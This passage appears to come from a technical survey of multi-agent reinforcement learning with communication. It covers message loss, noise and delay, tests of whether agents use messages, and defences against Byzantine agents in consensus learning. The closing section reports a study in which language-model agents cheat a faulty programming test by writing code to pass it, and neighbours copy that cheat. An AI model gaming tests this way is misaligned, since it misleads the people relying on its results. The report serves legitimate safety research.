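$$\tilde r=r+\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\Big[c_1\,\iota^{ji}\,I(m^{ji};a^i)-c_2\,(1-\iota^{ji})\,I(m^{ji};a^i)\Big]$$

where c₁ and c₂ are small weights. I(m; a) is the mutual information between a message and the receiver's action, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Two neural networks estimate it. Agents therefore earn extra for actions that depend on intact messages and lose reward for actions that depend on damaged ones.

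The next table compares average rewards on four small tasks when all messages arrive and when distance blocks most of them:

| Training | Tag | Spread | Reference | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect channel | 75.9 → 1.5 | −139 → −192 | 51.0 → 4.0 | −6.7 → −45.3 |
| 20% random loss | 70.3 → 68.7 | −145 → −141 | 54.4 → 52.8 | −6.8 → −27.3 |
| 20% loss and changed reward | 134.7 → 138.0 | −129 → −128 | 76.9 → 62.1 | −5.8 → −8.8 |
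| No messages | 5.2 → 71.2 | −195 → −170 | 2.4 → 41.0 | −75.5 → −7.8 |

Agents trained on a perfect channel failed badly when messages stopped arriving. Deleting some messages during training prevented most of this failure with little downside. Training on the same kind of message loss as in the test helped further, raising the new method's score on Spread from −128 to −98 under medium distance-based loss.

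The last row looks strange because losing messages shouldn't affect a team that never uses them. Most likely, these agents trained with empty message inputs but received real messages in the test, which they had never learned to handle. Heavy message loss empties the inputs again, so the second number in each cell is the better estimate of how well agents perform without communicating.

On that reading, the new method's success on Tag has little to do with messages, since it scored 138.0 when almost none arrived and 134.7 when all did. The changed reward seems to have improved the policies themselves. Most of the gain came from the penalty for depending on lost messages, which alone raised the score from 68.7 to 120.4. On Reference, however, the team performed worse when messages were lost. The results also vary widely, with standard deviations near 90 for the new method on Tag.

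### Noise

A noisy channel adds a random error to each number. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 and A sends 0 for "no cars" and 1 for "cars coming", B will misread about 31% of messages. If A sends 0 and 10, B will almost never misread one. Agents that train with noise can learn to space their messages out this way, so a realistic model also has to limit how large the numbers can be.

Messages made of bits cause another difficulty, because a bit can't change by a small amount, so it has no useful derivative. The 2025 paper on lossy messages describes a solution by Freed and colleagues, in which the sender adds some randomness when it encodes its message. The whole channel then behaves like one that adds noise to ordinary numbers, so the learning signal can pass through it.

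### Delay

A delayed message can still be useful if it arrives before the events it concerns. If cars take 30 seconds to travel from A to B, a message sent as they leave A that takes 10 seconds to arrive gives the agent at B 20 seconds to prepare. In a platoon, where vehicles react every tenth of a second, the same delay would make a message about braking useless.

An agent can also wait for late messages before it acts, but waiting has drawbacks too. In DACOM, another method that *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* describes, agents learn how long to wait for one another. TMC, designed for lost packets, stores earlier messages for the receiver to use until a new one arrives. This works well if the sender's situation changes slowly.

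### When to speak, and to whom

Agents can send fewer messages instead of shortening each one. In *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020), each agent has a second policy, a gate, that decides whether to send its current message. The gate resembles the event-triggered updates that reduce communication during training, except that the agents learn the trigger.

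Both the receivers and the sender's gate needed memory. When receivers got zeros instead of the last message they had received, the agents learned to send all the time. When the gate had no record of the last message sent, the agents also sent more often and cooperated less well. With memory, a receiver can take silence to mean that the last message is still roughly right.

An agent learns to close its communication gate only if sending messages lowers its reward. Canesse and colleagues found that the gate of IC3Net, an extension of CommNet, stayed open on their fully cooperative tasks, so it did not reduce communication. In ATOC, an agent learns a probability of communicating with each of the others. Chu and colleagues think such targeting matters less on networks where each agent has only a few neighbours.

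### Do agents use the messages?

A message can contain useful information without affecting the agents that receive it. Researchers therefore distinguish signalling, in which messages reflect what the sender observes or does, from listening, in which messages change what the receiver does.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) shows how misleading evidence of signalling can be. In its games, agents' messages were clearly related to their own actions, but in the vast majority of games the messages had no effect on the other agent. The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that communication couldn't influence learning. The senders' original messages were still just as closely related to their actions. This happened because each agent used one network to produce both messages and actions, and the relation disappeared when the networks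 were separate.

One way to test whether an agent uses the messages it receives is to predict its actions from them. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used this test and found that strings of bits could influence receivers almost as much as continuous messages. But if two predators see the same prey, one's message will predict the other's movement even if the other ignores the message.

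*Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) uses a more direct test. Each agent chooses an action from its observation alone, then chooses again with the messages, and the score is how often the messages correct a wrong choice. The test requires agents that have no memory and have also learned to act without messages.

Researchers can test whether an agent uses messages by giving it no other source of information. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of three predators was blind. When a teammate found the prey and broadcast a message, the blind predator turned round on the next step and headed for the prey. This is only one example, but it is hard to explain unless the blind predator used the message.

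The most common test of communication is to remove the messages and measure the loss of reward, but this can overstate how much the messages help. On Tag, agents trained with a perfect channel dropped from 75.9 to 1.5 without messages, while agents that had learned to act in silence apparently reached 71.2. Communication therefore added only about 5 points, and the rest of the drop came from giving the networks inputs they had never encountered. Scrambling, which substitutes messages from other episodes, avoids some of this problem because those messages look normal but contain no information about the current episode. To measure how much a channel helps, however, researchers have to train a second team without it.

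*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) compares average rewards with and without a communication channel. Ordinary learned messages changed the reward by 0.017 on an image task and −0.030 on a task called RedBlueDoors, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. When agents had to send a representation from which a network could reconstruct their observation, the reward rose by 0.27 and 0.81. Agents may fail to develop a useful code by trial and error because a sender gains nothing from informative messages while the receiver ignores them, and the receiver has no reason to pay attention while the messages are noise.

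### Could something else explain the gains?

Methods with learned messages usually have larger networks, more memory and extra training losses. These differences might explain the improvement, or the benchmarks might be so easy that agents hardly need to communicate.

Extra parameters alone don't seem to be enough. The ordinary channel in the autoencoder experiments added inputs and parameters but didn't increase reward. In the traffic experiments, all methods had hidden layers of the same size. DIAL still did worse than agents without learned messages on the grid, though it did slightly better in Monaco. Extra training losses are harder to rule out as an explanation, since the changed reward on Tag helped even when hardly any messages arrived.

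The objection about easy tasks is stronger. In one of the simpler StarCraft battles, Pina and colleagues found that messages sped up one learner but helped another less. The best of Shaik's centrally trained baselines didn't communicate while acting, yet it won more than 90% of its games in both hard battles at full range. Shaik took the baselines' scores from earlier papers and didn't test the new method with zero rounds of communication. Canesse and colleagues didn't test SLIM with a budget of zero either, so its strong results with one number per message could mean that it uses the channel very efficiently or that some tasks need little communication. The traffic junction is better evidence because its agents can't see one another.

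Pina and colleagues also varied how much agents need to communicate. Four predators with limited sight chased two prey on a 7×7 grid. The team earned 20 when at least two predators caught a prey together and lost 2, 3 or 4 when one tried alone. Ignoring later steps, an attempt has a positive expected reward if the probability that a teammate joins in is above 9%, 13% or 17%. With a penalty of 2, agents could do well without messages. With penalties of 3 and 4, silent agents failed. Agents using MARC or CommNet succeeded, but those using TarMAC or MASIA, another method with learned messages, did not, so having a channel didn't guarantee that agents would learn to use it.

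## What happens when one agent is faulty or dishonest?

When Zhang and colleagues proposed networked actor-critic learning in 2018, they argued, among other things, that a central controller makes a system less robust to attack. A network has no central target, but a single agent that breaks the averaging rule can still control what the whole team learns.

### One agent that ignores its neighbours

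Suppose lights A, B and C again hold 9, 0 and 0 and average with Metropolis weights, but A never changes its number:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 7.33 | 6.30 |
| 35 | 9 | 8.94 | 8.91 |

If all three followed the rule, they would agree on 3. Instead, B and C end up at 9, whatever numbers they started with. A doesn't have to send anything false for this to happen, and the cause could be either a broken receiver or a selfish design.

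*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) applies this to the second 2018 algorithm, in which agents share and average the parameters of their critics and their models of the team's reward. The adversary trains its critic and reward model on its own rewards. It sends out their parameters but doesn't average in the ones it receives. The paper proves that, with probability 1, every agent's critic and reward model converge to the ones that fit the adversary's rewards alone. All the actors then follow the gradient of the adversary's objective, up to the error of the critic and reward model.

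In the earlier example, releasing A's traffic benefited A but hurt the team. If A ignores its neighbours' messages, all three lights learn that releasing A's traffic raises the "team" reward from −8 to −2. B would then learn to keep the road clear for A's cars, however long the cars on B's own side street have to wait.

The theorem covers only one adversary, which sends the same parameters to all its neighbours. It otherwise keeps most of the 2018 assumptions, including linear critics and full observability. The network must still bring the agents into agreement on average, and the line of three lights does so even when A ignores the others' numbers. The equal-influence assumption fails, because the weights on A's number now add up to 4/3 across the team instead of 1, and those on B's add up to only 2/3.

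Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta simulated five agents on a 6×6 grid, each with its own target square. An agent's reward fell with its distance from the target and with each collision. Every agent could exchange messages directly with every other. The agents used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. After 200 episodes without an adversary, all five had learned nearly optimal policies. When one of the five was an adversary, only the adversary did well. This fits the theorem, because the adversary's reward gives the other four a reason to keep out of its way but none to reach their own targets.

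### Dropping the extreme values

The usual defence is trimmed averaging. The agents choose a number H, the most dishonest agents they want to tolerate. In each round, an agent then does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. It drops the H highest, or as many of them as lie above its own value.
3. It drops the H lowest, or as many of them as lie below its own value.
4. It averages the rest with its own value.

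In a network of five agents that can all exchange messages directly, four honest agents hold 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a mean of 5, and the fifth always sends 100. Under plain averaging, the honest agents would all drift to 100. With H = 1, they move to 5, 6, 6 and 6 after one round and eventually agree on 6. If the fifth agent always sends −100 instead, they agree on 4. The fifth agent can still shift the result, but not outside the range of the honest values.

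Trimming also discards a lot of honest information, so the network needs spare links. On the line of three lights with H = 1, C has only one neighbour and drops that neighbour's value whenever it differs from C's own. B drops both of its neighbours' values if one is higher than its own and the other is lower. The lights may then stop learning from one another.

To tolerate H faulty or dishonest agents, the network is usually required to be (2H + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. An agent may discard up to 2H values, so with 2H + 1 outside neighbours it still keeps one. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) cites the rule that a network linking every pair of n agents is n/2-robust, rounded up. Tolerating one liar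 therefore takes at least five agents, and tolerating two takes nine. A grid of traffic lights of any size fails the requirement even for one liar, because two corner lights, each taken as a group, have only two neighbours each and one of them would need three. Checking the condition for an arbitrary network is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

### An honest outlier looks like a liar

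Suppose four of five traffic lights earn −4 each, and the fifth sends messages consistent with a reward of −14. The correct average is −6 if the fifth light is honest, and −4, the average over the other four, if it is lying. The other lights receive the same messages either way, so no rule can give them the right answer in both cases. Trimmed averaging gives −4, so if the fifth light is honest, the team ignores its severe jam.

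*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves a general version of this. A Byzantine agent may send anything, including different messages to different neighbours. If such agents may be present, no algorithm can always find the exact value function for the honest agents' average reward. An algorithm can find the value function for a weighted average of their rewards, but if up to f agents may be Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight to more than the number of honest agents minus f. With four honest lights and one dishonest one, an algorithm can guarantee a positive weight to at most three of the honest lights.

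Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, work out how large the error can be when agents evaluate a fixed policy. Each honest agent drops the q highest and q lowest values it receives for every critic parameter separately, averages the rest with its own, and then corrects the result using its own reward. Wu and colleagues prove that the honest agents' critics come to agree. With suitable step sizes, the squared error falls roughly like ln k / k after k steps, until it reaches a floor proportional to

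$$\delta^2\left(\frac{N}{m}-1\right)$$

Here δ² bounds how much the honest agents' rewards vary around their mean, N is the number of honest agents, and m is the smallest number of values, including its own, that any honest agent averages after trimming. If all honest agents receive the same reward, δ is zero and the attack leaves no lasting error. In the example of the three lights, where the rewards are −8, −4 and −3, the variance is 4.7.

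The second factor measures how sparse the network is. With 99 honest agents, one Byzantine agent and a link between every pair, each honest agent averages 98 values at q = 1, and the factor is 0.01. If each agent has only six neighbours, it averages five values and the factor rises to 18.8. The theorem also requires q to be at least the number of Byzantine neighbours and less than a third of the number of honest neighbours. Some honest agent must still be able to reach every other honest agent after all Byzantine agents and any q of each honest agent's remaining incoming links are removed.

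### Trimming one number instead of many

Trimming each parameter separately leaves a loophole. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, show it with three honest agents that learn the team's reward in two states, 0 and 1. In state s, agent i earns i − 4s, so the average is 2 − 4s. Their model has two parameters, an intercept and a slope, and a fourth agent always sends 5 and −10. After trimming, the honest agents estimate a reward above 3 in state 0, although none of them ever earns more than 3 there. The liar can pull the intercept up and the slope down, each by an amount that passes the filter, and the two errors combine. (Four agents are one too few for the robustness condition, so this is an illustration of the weakness, not a counterexample to a theorem.)

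Protecting whole parameter vectors exactly would require a number of honest agents proportional to the length of the vector. Figura, Lin and colleagues instead reduce each neighbour's vector to a single number. This works because agents with the same linear features φ can only move their critics in one direction at a given step, the direction of φ:

1. Each agent updates its critic using its own reward and sends the new parameters to its neighbours.
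2. The receiver measures how far each neighbour's new parameters lie from its own old ones in the direction of φ, and divides by the step size and the squared length of φ. The result estimates the neighbour's temporal-difference error, and is exact if the two critics agreed beforehand.
3. The receiver trims these estimates as above and averages the rest.
4. It applies the averaged error to its own old parameters.

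The agents treat their models of the team's reward in the same way. A dishonest agent can send any vector, but the vector affects the receiver only through one number per model, and only if that number isn't trimmed.

The guarantee requires at most H Byzantine agents and a (2H + 1)-robust network. The honest agents must also see the full state and all actions, and the Byzantine agents' policies must converge. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the honest agents' critics converge to a bounded region around the correct parameters for the honest team, and their policies converge to a region around a local optimum of that team's approximated objective. Differences in the honest agents' rewards enlarge the region. If their rewards are identical, the critics' region shrinks to a point.

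Figura, Lin and colleagues tested a neural-network version, which trims the hidden layers parameter by parameter and uses the one-number method for the output layer. Five agents navigated a 6×6 grid for 10,000 episodes, with five random seeds per scenario:

| Adversary | Result without trimming | Result with H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Greedy: ignores all messages | The others serve the adversary's objective | The others do well |
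| Faulty: always sends the same parameters | The others do poorly | The others do well |
| Strategic: trains the shared critic on the negative of the others' rewards | The others learn to lower their own returns | Near-optimal |

Trimming barely reduced performance here when every agent was honest, even though the agents had different targets and therefore different rewards. In theory, the loss could be larger, so this result may not hold for teams in which one member's rewards differ greatly from the others'.

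### When only the links are under attack

Stronger guarantees are possible if all agents are honest and an attacker can only alter or delete messages in transit. In Lee and Panagou's *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent passes on its neighbours' messages, so copies of the same message arrive by different routes. If an attacker can corrupt at most one transmission per time step, a receiver accepts a message once two copies match, because a single corrupted copy cannot match any other.

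For this to work, every two agents must have either no routes of at most two links between them or at least three, and the pairs with at least three must connect the whole team. (If up to F transmissions can be corrupted, the thresholds are 2F + 1 routes and F + 1 matching copies.) Checking this condition takes time proportional to the cube of the number of agents. Linking three hub agents to everyone, for example, satisfies it. With ten agents, this takes 24 of the 45 possible links.

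The receivers then use only genuine messages, and trust between agents is always mutual, so no agent gains extra influence. Lee and Panagou prove that the critics converge to the same limits as without an attack, and that the actors converge to stable equilibria of the attack-free learning process. The proof assumes linear critics and full observability. In simulations with neural networks, ten agents had to form a circle while an attacker altered one or two transmissions. Without an attack, the method earned as much reward as plain averaging. Under attack, plain averaging, parameter-by-parameter trimming and the projection method all settled at lower rewards.

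Their Q-learning version, published a few months earlier, converges to the optimal values despite such attacks. It counts attacks differently and needs seven routes to withstand one corrupted link per communication round. In the test, ten robots had to choose the best pair for each of six tasks. The method found all six optimal pairs, while a trimming method got four wrong. However, communication was barely limited in this test, because the network had 42 of the 45 possible links.

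Comparing copies doesn't expose an agent that sends the same false parameters to all its neighbours. The copies match, so the neighbours accept them.

### Lying and acting badly

An agent can also send accurate messages and still act badly. Suppose light A is stuck on red but reports its rewards correctly. No averaging rule can clear its queue. The other lights can still learn A's true effect on the team and adapt, provided A's behaviour stays the same. Trimming may make matters worse, because A's neighbours are likely to discard its very low rewards.

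| Fault during training | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Links alter messages, agents are honest | Comparing relayed copies | The same limits as without an attack |
| An agent sends false parameters | Trimming, ideally of one number per model | An error that grows with differences in reward |
| An agent acts badly | None of these methods prevents it | The others adapt if its policy settles |

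Figura, Lin and colleagues state that their honest agents look for the best policy with the adversary present, and that this policy may be much worse than the best one without it. The guarantee no longer applies if the adversary keeps changing its behaviour, though their simulated agents coped with adversaries that were still learning. The researchers suggest that agents might identify an adversary by monitoring one another's policies, but don't offer a method.

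All these defences protect training, but a trained light that relies on messages while acting can still receive a false warning from A that cars are coming. Trimming can't filter it out, because only A has data on the cars it has just released.

### Copying among language-model agents

Bad behaviour can also spread through a network without any parameter averaging. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed language-model agents in 12 networks of 256, where each agent could read its six neighbours' code from the previous round. Their programming problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and one planted agent cheated by writing code to pass it anyway. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The models' parameters were fixed throughout, so the agents were imitating text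 they had read, and trimming parameters would not prevent this. The two groups weren't assigned at random, but in a separate controlled test with GPT-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to the shared record raised cheating from 9% to 86%. Imitation also depended on the model and the situation. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%, and no agent cheated on a second problem.
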